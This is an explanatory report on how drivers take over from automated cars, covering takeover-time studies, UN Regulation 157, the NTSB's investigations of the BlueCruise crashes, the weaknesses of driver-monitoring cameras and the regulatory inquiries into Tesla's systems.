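| Time budget | Distance covered at 70 mph | Not in control: overall mean | Not in control: holding a device |
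|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 94 m | 33% | 56% |
| 5 s | 156 m | 7% | 18% |
| 7 s | 219 m | 1.4% | 5% |
| 10 s | 313 m | 0.16% | 0.9% |

Holding a device raises the mean takeover time by only a third, but it makes drivers nearly six times as likely to be late when they have 10 seconds to take over. In 10,000 requests, that is about 92 late takeovers instead of 16.

A car travelling at 70 mph needs 70 metres to brake to a stop. If the driver is asked to take over 7 seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle, they have to start braking within 4.8 seconds. About 20% of drivers holding a device would take longer than that.

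These percentages illustrate the problem and should not be used to predict crash rates. The curve assumes that drivers respond at the same speed whatever the time budget, but they respond faster when they have less time. It also leaves out drivers who are asleep or ill and may not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from such extreme cases and that their data cannot establish a safe time budget.

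### How much warning to give

More warning time helps, even though drivers use part of it to wait longer before acting. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with 2 extra seconds started braking about 1 second later, which left them about 1 more second for the manoeuvre. In another experiment, described by the research software company iMotions, few drivers who had been watching a video could handle a road hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, but most could with 5 or 8 seconds.

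Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but some researchers consider that too short for distracted drivers. The time budgets recommended in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. These budgets left drivers an average of 6 seconds after taking over, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. These figures don't measure how well people drive in the remaining seconds.

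Very early requests also have drawbacks, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long this particular driver will need to take over, from signs such as where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free, and add a safety margin. This makes sense for a planned exit, when the car can time the request. It helps less when an obstacle appears suddenly, because the car cannot give more warning than its sensors allow.

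### UN Regulation 157

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The original version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. They took effect in January 2023.

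The regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand". When the car issues one, it must automatically suspend whatever the driver was doing on its built-in screens, but it cannot stop the driver from using a phone or reading a newspaper.

If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the start of the request, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. It then turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

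These rules make the slowest drivers less dangerous, because someone who takes 12 seconds to take over will find the car already slowing down. But if the car holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at the normal limit, it needs about 200 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 520 metres from 130 km/h. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

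Mercedes-Benz and BMW pioneered Level 3 cars in Europe, and both have now dropped the feature from the models that introduced it.

Mercedes won German approval for its Drive Pilot system in 2021 and later offered it in the United States. WardsAuto reports that it worked there only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. According to EVMagz, it also needed good weather and a vehicle in front to follow, and drivers had 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over. In Germany, its maximum speed eventually rose to 95 km/h. The updated S-Class, which arrived in January 2026, and the updated EQS both lack Drive Pilot. InsideEVs notes that it had been the only certified Level 3 system in the United States.

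BMW has left its own system, Personal Pilot, out of the updated 7 Series because of weak demand, although development continues, Padeanu reported in November in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). A third company, Stellantis, shelved its Level 3 project before selling any cars with it, according to S&P Global (2026).

The companies cite mainly commercial and regulatory reasons. Customers paid thousands of euros for a feature they could rarely use, and Mercedes had to seek approval in each US state separately. The feature's narrow limits may partly reflect the difficulty of giving drivers enough warning, since a car must detect trouble much farther ahead at higher speeds.

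Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4, which its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, expects in production cars only after 2030, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Until then it is promoting a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as motorways, but drivers have to supervise it constantly.

### Failures without a request

Almost all of these takeover times are measured from a request, and a silent failure does not produce one. Gold and colleagues told drivers that the car would alert them whenever they needed to take over, and in the experiment it did. If a real car fails to detect a stopped vehicle, it gives no alert, and a driver who is reading has no reason to look up. There is then no upper limit on how long the driver might take to notice the problem, and a 10-second budget that starts with a request offers no protection.

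A request can also come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes in situations they could not handle. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest group of drivers in any of the 129 studies needed an average of 0.69 seconds to take over.

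Silent failures can matter as much as slow drivers, even when they are rare. Suppose a car meets 10,000 dangerous situations that it cannot handle, detects 99% of them and gives 10 seconds' warning each time. On the calculation above, drivers holding a device would respond too late to about 91 of the 9,900 requests. The other 100 situations would produce no request, and drivers who were looking away could miss all of them. A longer time budget would reduce the number of late responses but not the number of undetected situations.

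## How well drivers drive after taking over

Takeover time ends at a driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake pedal, so it does not measure whether that movement was a good idea, and a faster takeover can be more dangerous. Suppose two cars travelling at 70 mph each request a takeover 7 seconds before they would reach a stopped vehicle. The first driver swerves into the next lane after 1 second without checking the mirror. A car in that lane is 12 metres behind and closing at 6 metres per second, so it will hit the swerving car in 2 seconds unless someone reacts. The second driver checks the mirror, sees that the next lane is occupied and brakes after 3 seconds, slowing by 5 metres per second every second and stopping 27 metres short of the stopped vehicle.

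### Measuring the quality of a takeover

Time to collision is the distance to another object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Its lowest value during a manoeuvre shows how close the driver came to a crash. In the example, the lowest value is 2 seconds or less for the driver who swerved and 3.3 seconds for the driver who braked.

McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, reviewed 83 takeover studies and found that researchers use many different measures of quality. Each has weaknesses:

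| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the driver came to a crash | Misses the car in the next lane if researchers calculate it only for the obstacle ahead |
| Peak braking, steering or sideways acceleration | How violent the manoeuvre was | Hard braking may be the right response |
| Lane deviation | How much the car wanders | Tells little about a driver who needs to change lanes |
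| Mirror checks | Whether and when the driver looked for other traffic | A glance does not prove that the driver understood the scene |
| Crashes | Whether the takeover failed | Leaves out near misses, and small experiments produce few crashes |

Delay affects most of these measures. A driver who starts late has to brake harder or swerve more sharply, even if the decision is sensible. McDonald and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether poor control comes from a late start or a bad choice.

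### The first minute

Drivers usually look at the road within a second of a request to take over, but need longer to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. In a 2017 meta-analysis that McDonald and colleagues review, drivers took longest to take over in moderate traffic, at about 16 vehicles per kilometre, probably because they could not tell at once whether they had room to change lanes, as they could on an emptier or busier road. Other studies in the review found more crashes and shorter times to collision in denser traffic.

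Drivers take even longer to steer steadily. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) had people travel in a self-driving car on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off after every six minutes of automated driving on one trip, and when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for at least 10 seconds on another. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the automation resumed.

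The 37 drivers whose results the researchers analysed made few steering corrections in the first 10 seconds after taking over. Corrections then rose sharply, as did variation in the car's position in its lane, and both settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers kept their eyes fairly steadily on the road ahead when the automation switched off on a fixed schedule, but their gaze kept shifting for up to 40 seconds when it switched off after a long look away.

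These drivers had no obstacle to avoid, so the 10-second delay does not mean people need 10 seconds to respond to an emergency. The two trips are also hard to compare because the study was designed so that drivers were looking away on the second trip, and inattention may explain their worse control just as well as surprise does. The study did not compare this minute with ordinary manual driving, so it shows when steering stopped changing but does not show when it returned to normal.

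Still, the result suggests that a driver can take the wheel within the time budget without yet being able to control the car steadily. A driver who uses the full 10 seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows could be steering unsteadily half a minute later.

### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

Some drivers respond badly even while looking at the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside and revealed either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about 3 seconds ahead. The object had also been briefly visible several seconds earlier, as the participant came through a bend.

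The researchers ran three experiments with increasingly thorough preparation:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Preparation | Brief instruction to supervise | Written manual stressing the driver's responsibility | Half-hour class, with videos of hazards the car would not detect |
| Reminders | None | To watch the road | To watch the road; for half the drivers, also to hold the wheel |
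| Car's response to the object | Braked by itself | None | None |
| Result | 6 drivers steered away | 5 drivers crashed | 16 drivers crashed |

Without reminders, more than a third of drivers looked away for over 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The reminders in the second experiment eliminated glances that long. But in the two experiments where the car did not brake, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed.

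Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes in the third experiment. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues studied video of the same 76 drivers. All but one watched the road continuously for the last 2 seconds. Drivers who had to hold the wheel did not steer significantly earlier than the others, and nearly half of those who crashed never tried to steer.

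Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. One had been about to steer round the bag, but thought the car would do it. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Drivers with high trust also steered later, typically 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust.

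The evidence on trust is weaker than this contrast suggests, because drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit an object may report high trust to explain the crash. McDonald and colleagues found conflicting results in other studies, some of which linked higher trust to more crashes and one to fewer. Inattention may also have contributed to the crashes. In the third experiment, 38% of drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of drivers who did not crash.

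The 28% figure does not estimate crash rates on real roads, because the drivers knew they were in a test with staff in the car, and the obstacles were soft. Some said hitting the obstacle probably would not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene. But a false expectation would be at least as dangerous with a real obstacle.

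A driver monitoring system that checks only gaze or hands could have rated most of these drivers as attentive until they crashed, because it cannot detect who they think is responsible for braking. Such checks are still useful against sleep and long glances away from the road. Holding the wheel may also help with other failures, such as a sudden swerve. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which drivers responded better to a lane drift that came without warning when the car made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road.

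*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, similarly found that drivers supervising the automation responded to hazards later than people driving by hand and came closer to a collision. But it found no consistent sign that they were slower to look at the hazards. Most people driving by hand acted before a hazard fully developed.

### Drowsy and newly woken drivers

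Supervising a self-driving car can make people sleepy. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* describes an experiment in which people who had followed their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and nodded off more often during and after an automated drive than a manual one.

Tired drivers who stay awake often take over about as quickly as alert ones, according to several experiments in the review by McDonald and colleagues. In one experiment, drowsy drivers took a normal time to respond but then swerved more sharply.

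Waking a sleeping driver is riskier. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study of 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before. They had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep while the car drove. The car then raised the seat, sounded an alarm and gave them 30 seconds to take over.

Performance after a nap depended heavily on how deeply people had slept and little on how long. People who woke from the lightest stage of sleep were clearly slower to take over than those already awake. People who woke from deeper sleep were not significantly slower, but they made more driving errors, which a test of takeover time alone would have missed.

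After drivers woke from deeper sleep, their brain activity still had features of sleep, but their hearts beat faster than usual. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the stress of taking over may explain the faster heartbeat. If so, a sensor that relied on heart rate could misclassify a half-asleep driver as alert.

Newly woken drivers probably need much more time than current Level 3 rules give them. *Resync* (2021) summarises earlier simulator work in which sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds. Driving was significantly impaired when people had 15 seconds to take over, while 60 seconds appeared to be enough. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. Tomzig and colleagues cite a 2011 Air Canada flight on which a first officer resumed work less than a minute after waking. Seven passengers were injured in the resulting incident,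 and investigators identified grogginess after sleep as the main cause.

### Other tasks, age and practice

Holding a phone or other device delays a takeover, and McDonald and colleagues found that it also leads to more wandering in the lane and shorter times to collision than using a mounted device. Even hands-free tasks can make control worse. Drivers who have been doing another task tend to brake instead of steering, perhaps to gain time to think. Braking may be sensible on an empty road but risky with another vehicle close behind. Banning other tasks also has a drawback, since several studies found that they help drivers stay alert.

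Experiments have produced conflicting results on how age affects driving after a takeover. In one experiment, people aged 60 to 79 braked more than people aged 19 to 28 and had fewer collisions. In another, people aged 60 to 81 had more collisions than people aged 20 to 35. The age groups also differed in driving experience, so the results do not support a simple rule about older drivers.

Practice has a much clearer benefit. Drivers respond about a second faster in their second takeover. With repetition, they also crash less often and keep a longer time to collision, although each repetition helps less than the one before. In one study, drivers made more steering corrections after a takeover than in manual driving, but this difference disappeared after 10 takeovers. A driver whose car rarely requires a takeover may never get that much practice.

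Experiencing one failure may not prepare a driver for a different one. In the second experiment by Victor and colleagues, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of the 16 drivers did not correct it, and five drivers hit the rubbish bag 15 minutes later. The drift may have been poor preparation, because the car eventually steered itself back if the driver did nothing.

### What a warning should tell the driver

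A basic takeover request signals that the driver must act but doesn't identify the problem. The form of the signal modestly affects how quickly drivers respond. In one experiment, they responded about 0.2 seconds faster when sound, light or vibration were combined than when one was used alone. In another, drivers who received only a visual request wandered more in their lane than those who also heard a sound.

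Other warnings describe the hazard or recommend a response, for example by projecting a green shape onto a free lane. McDonald and colleagues found that these warnings did not consistently make drivers respond faster, but generally led to safer braking decisions. The warnings can be most helpful to drivers who are new to takeovers. In one study, drivers who heard only a generic alert improved more between their first and second takeovers than drivers who received more information, which suggests that the extra information partly compensated for inexperience.

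More information can also hinder drivers. One display blocked the driver's view of the road for the whole time budget, and takeovers became slower. Vibration on the driver's left side, meant as a hint about direction, did not make people move left. For an urgent takeover, the best-supported design is therefore a sound with a short visual cue that shows where the hazard or the free lane is without covering the road. A longer explanation suits a planned takeover better. Advice to change lanes also has to be right, because a driver with a few seconds left may follow it without checking.

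Even a plain takeover request can correct drivers' false expectation that the car will act. In related test-track experiments, none of the drivers crashed when an automated car issued a takeover request before the same kind of obstacle appeared. Takeover requests work only if the car detects that it needs help.

### Evidence outside the simulator

Simulator studies have found that people drive worse, respond later and manoeuvre more aggressively after a period of automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues point out in *Automation Aftereffects* that nobody knew how far these findings applied to real driving. They tested 17 people, who had to take over a real car on a test track and drive through a road-work zone.

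Test-track studies have found only minor after-effects of this kind. The realistic setting may be one reason, but timing is a more likely one, because studies differ in how long after the takeover request the hazard comes into view. Drivers who have several seconds of manual control before they meet a hazard have an easier task than those who meet it at once. The track results therefore do not show that simulators exaggerate the danger of an urgent takeover.

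Victor and colleagues showed in a real car that drivers can watch a hazard and still fail to act. The evidence here for the 40-second recovery and the effects of waking from sleep is weaker because it comes from simulators. Even a test track lacks ordinary traffic. Pipkorn and colleagues note that more realistic tests would raise serious ethical problems because of the risk of a crash. As a result, researchers have the least direct evidence about urgent takeovers in real traffic, where a poor response would do the most harm.

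## Partial driving automation and driver monitoring on public roads

Some of the best records of urgent takeovers in real traffic come from investigations of Level 2 crashes, in which drivers had to notice the hazard without a takeover request. Level 2 cars are now common. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), 54% of 2023 models from nine large carmakers could stay centred in a lane, and most could also control their own speed.

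### The early Autopilot crashes

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing the road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which monitored driver engagement by sensing force on the steering wheel. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and sensed that force for a total of 25 seconds.

In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a motorway barrier. The driver, who had been playing a game on a phone, died.

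After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked carmakers to monitor drivers more effectively and to stop their systems from working in conditions they were not designed for. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes wheel sensing as an inadequate way to keep drivers engaged. A driver can nudge the wheel without looking up, and a hand resting on it may apply too little force to register.

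NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened a defect inquiry into Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned Autopilot on, and suspended access for those who repeatedly ignored warnings.

When NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024, it had linked misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing and drivers could decline or reverse part of the update. The new inquiry was still open in 2025. The recall is evidence that Autopilot's safeguards were weak, but it does not show that the update fixed them.

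### How a car monitors its driver

Ford's BlueCruise, a newer Level 2 system, monitors drivers with a camera as well as a wheel sensor. In its hands-required mode, the car warns the driver after 15 seconds without force on the wheel. In its hands-free mode, which works only on selected motorways, the car relies on the camera once the driver has switched the system on.

The camera sits on top of the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. Software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument display, the central touchscreen or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the warnings escalate as follows:

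1. A timer starts when the driver looks away from the windscreen.
2. After 5 seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the chime comes 3 seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
4. If that fails, the car slows to about 10 km/h or stops.

Even a 0.2-second look at the windscreen normally resets the timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds without getting a warning, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At 70 mph, the car would travel 150 metres each time the driver looked away.

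### Why the Fords did not brake

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away.

Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, unless the sensors had detected them moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for one could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cutoff.

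Automatic emergency braking still worked above 65 mph, but only when the combined radar and camera data gave high confidence in the hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. In one of the crashes, the car's sensors registered the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required 5. It was therefore predictable that the system would fail without warning to brake for a stopped vehicle in these conditions, and that only the driver could prevent a crash.

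### San Antonio

On 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why the car had stopped.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, and the car had sounded alerts for looking away 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The camera system recorded where the driver looked in the last 5 seconds:

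| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

Each brief look at the road reset the timer. The driver watched the road for only 1 of the 5 seconds, but the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car displays. A monitor that measures each glance separately can miss a driver who is hardly watching the road. The NTSB estimated that this driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

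The last alert came early enough for the driver to prevent the crash. If the car could slow by 7 metres per second every second, stopping in time would have used up about 2.4 of the remaining 8 seconds, leaving the driver more than 5 seconds to see the Honda, understand that it was not moving and start braking. The alert may have made him look up, but he did not keep watching the road.

The NTSB attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. The driver had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles and appeared to understand BlueCruise, so ignorance of the system was an unlikely explanation. It would also be difficult to look away for half of a 30-second period while steering by hand at 75 mph, which supports the NTSB's conclusion. However, the glances alone do not prove that automation caused the distraction, because people also look at navigation screens when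 driving by hand.

### Philadelphia

A week later, at 3:16 am on 3 March, a Ford Mach-E hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia. One had reportedly broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both of those drivers died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

The camera system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds before impact, and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

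NTSB investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked a test driver to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded every look at the phone as a look at the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The system correctly classified looks at the top of the dashboard, just below the windscreen, as looks away from the road.

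The driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol level was between 0.14% and 0.19%, above the legal limit of 0.08%, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Ford's camera system was not designed to detect impairment.

Speeding gave her less time to react. The stopped cars could have been in view for about 5 seconds at the Ford's speed, or nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit. Braking at the rate used in the San Antonio calculation would have taken up some of that time, leaving her about 2.7 seconds to respond instead of about 6.5. She may have had even less, because a car ahead of her could have blocked her view until it swerved around the stopped vehicles.

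Ford's optional speed-limit feature was apparently off. Even with it on, drivers could set BlueCruise up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB listed the speeding and Ford's poor integration of the feature as contributing factors.

The evidence that she relied too much on the automation is weaker than in San Antonio. Investigators could not interview her or examine her phone, and did not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise. Alcohol alone might explain why she did not react. The phone test shows only that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert.

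Gaze monitoring can therefore fail in a more basic way than in the Volvo test-track crashes, where the drivers really were watching the obstacle.

### Stricter tests

European tests address some of these weaknesses. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, requires eye tracking for its top ratings and sets stricter standards than Ford's system met:

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's standard |
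|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | Usually 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the wheel | Not detected | Detected in set positions to the left and right of the top |

These standards might have helped in San Antonio, but perhaps only at the last moment. Both alerts would have come at least 2 seconds earlier. But in the last 5 seconds, no look away lasted long enough to trigger the 3-second alert. The 10-second total would have counted the driver's repeated looks at the screen, but any 2-second look at the road would have reset it. If that had happened shortly before the second long look away, the total might have reached 10 seconds too late for the car to stop.

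The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The US has no equivalent standard. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require systems that count repeated short glances, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and give earlier warnings. It asked Ford to make the same changes, to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and to limit speeding more strictly. The NTSB can only make recommendations, so neither NHTSA nor Ford has to follow them.

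The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also began rating Level 2 safeguards in 2024. Its tests check whether a system detects that the driver is looking away or holding an object like a phone, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can defeat it. IIHS rated 11 of the first 14 systems, including BlueCruise, "poor" and none "good". The NTSB notes that BlueCruise still compared favourably with other carmakers' systems, but this reflects the low general standard more than the quality of Ford's safeguards.

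### How drivers adapt

Warnings also change what drivers do. In an IIHS study (Mueller et al., 2025), people drove a car that required them to keep their hands on the wheel. According to the NTSB, they received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Over time, the drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but this did not reliably make them more attentive.

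A quick response to a warning is a poor measure of how well a monitoring system works, because the driver may have learned only what action silences the warning. The share of time drivers watch the road between warnings would be a better measure.

Better automation can also make monitoring harder. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks while using a carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than while using its earlier one. This is consistent with laboratory evidence that people check reliable machines less.

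Drivers' beliefs vary with the system too. In an IIHS survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. All three groups were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing so while driving by hand. A survey cannot establish whether the systems created these beliefs or attracted buyers who already held them, but either way the cars need monitoring that works for drivers who misunderstand their role.

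### Whether Level 2 prevents crashes

Level 2 could still make driving safer overall if it prevented more crashes than inattention caused. The best way to test this is to compare cars that have Level 2 with similar cars that have only collision warnings and emergency braking, which are known to reduce crashes.

Cicchino (2024) of IIHS compared the crash rates of cars with and without Level 2 systems, using BMWs from 2013 to 2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and controlling for factors such as headlight quality and visibility. The cars with Level 2 did not have lower crash rates. IIHS concluded that these systems were mainly a convenience.

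The study covers only two manufacturers and old systems, so it provides little evidence about BlueCruise or recent Teslas. It also compares cars that have Level 2 with cars that do not, and many owners may rarely have turned it on. In that case, the system would have only a small effect on the total number of crashes, whether it made driving safer or more dangerous.

According to Tesla's figures, its cars crash less often per mile with driver assistance on than the average US car does. These figures are weak evidence because people use the systems more in some conditions than others, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Drivers also take over in difficult situations, so a crash that follows may count as a manual-driving crash. A convincing study would compare the same kinds of roads, cars and drivers with the system on and off. There is not yet good evidence that adding automated steering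 to modern crash-avoidance features prevents crashes.

### What crash reports miss

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule covers crashes in which someone dies or is taken to a hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is involved. But carmakers can report only the crashes they know about.

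Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Ford's cars transmitted data about BlueCruise, but not whether the airbags had inflated.

By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine other carmakers had each reported fewer than ten. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes from data that its cars sent automatically, so it probably finds crashes that other companies miss, and its higher count does not mean that its cars are the most dangerous. The database also can't be used to calculate crash rates, because carmakers do not have to report how many miles people drive with the systems on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require mileage reporting, and in 2026 it closed the request as unmet.

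Even when a carmaker reports a crash, important evidence may be missing. The main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing about the San Antonio crash, for reasons investigators could not determine. For the Philadelphia crash, it saved only the 2 seconds before impact, which was too little to establish when the car ahead had swerved. Without Ford's help retrieving the data, investigators could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on in either crash.

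EU rules require new cars to record the status of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In 2024, NHTSA planned to consider similar requirements for Level 2 systems, but it dropped the plan in 2025.

### Tesla's supervised system in 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can follow a route through city streets, but it is still a Level 2 system. NHTSA is investigating two different kinds of failure:

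| Investigation | Concern | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Opened October 2024 | Crashes in fog and other poor visibility, where the car failed to alert the driver | Initially about 2.4 million cars after four crashes; now 3.2 million cars |
| Opened October 2025 | Traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane | 2.88 million cars; 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries |

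The initial figures come from Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In spring 2026, NHTSA upgraded the visibility inquiry to an "engineering analysis", which can lead to a recall, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

Drivers may struggle to act as backup in fog or when a car runs a red light. In fog, the driver as well as the car may fail to see a hazard in time, so a missing alert removes one of the few remaining protections. At a red light, the driver may expect the car to stop until it is almost at the junction, which leaves little time to intervene.

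NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas in July 2026 without a recall, because it had found little demonstrated hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports.

Outsiders often cannot judge individual crashes because Tesla withholds details from its public filings. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, has tried to identify the fatal crashes in those filings by matching them to known crashes. In two of them, in Florida and Arizona in October 2025, other vehicles hit Teslas that had stopped in live motorway lanes, and both Tesla drivers died. Popa (2026) explains in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the filings confirm that driver assistance was engaged and the cars were stationary, but that Tesla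 blacked out the description of each crash and the software version.

The missing details matter because a car might stop for several reasons. The software may have made a mistake, the driver may have braked, or the car may have stopped because the driver had not responded to warnings. In the last case, a measure meant to protect an inattentive driver would have created a new hazard.

In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) linked another redacted filing to a crash in which a Tesla crossed a motorway median and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes in the filings.

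A European regulator has also kept evidence private. In April 2026, the Netherlands approved FSD under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. According to Popa, the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, and an EU-wide vote is expected in October. Because the review is sealed, outside researchers cannot check how the regulator weighed the risk of inattentive drivers.

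### What "engaged" does not establish

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, the Associated Press reported.

The pedal data make it unlikely that FSD caused the car to accelerate. Without those data, someone might have blamed the software because it had been in use just before the crash. The data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator, but the driver may have mistaken it for the brake.

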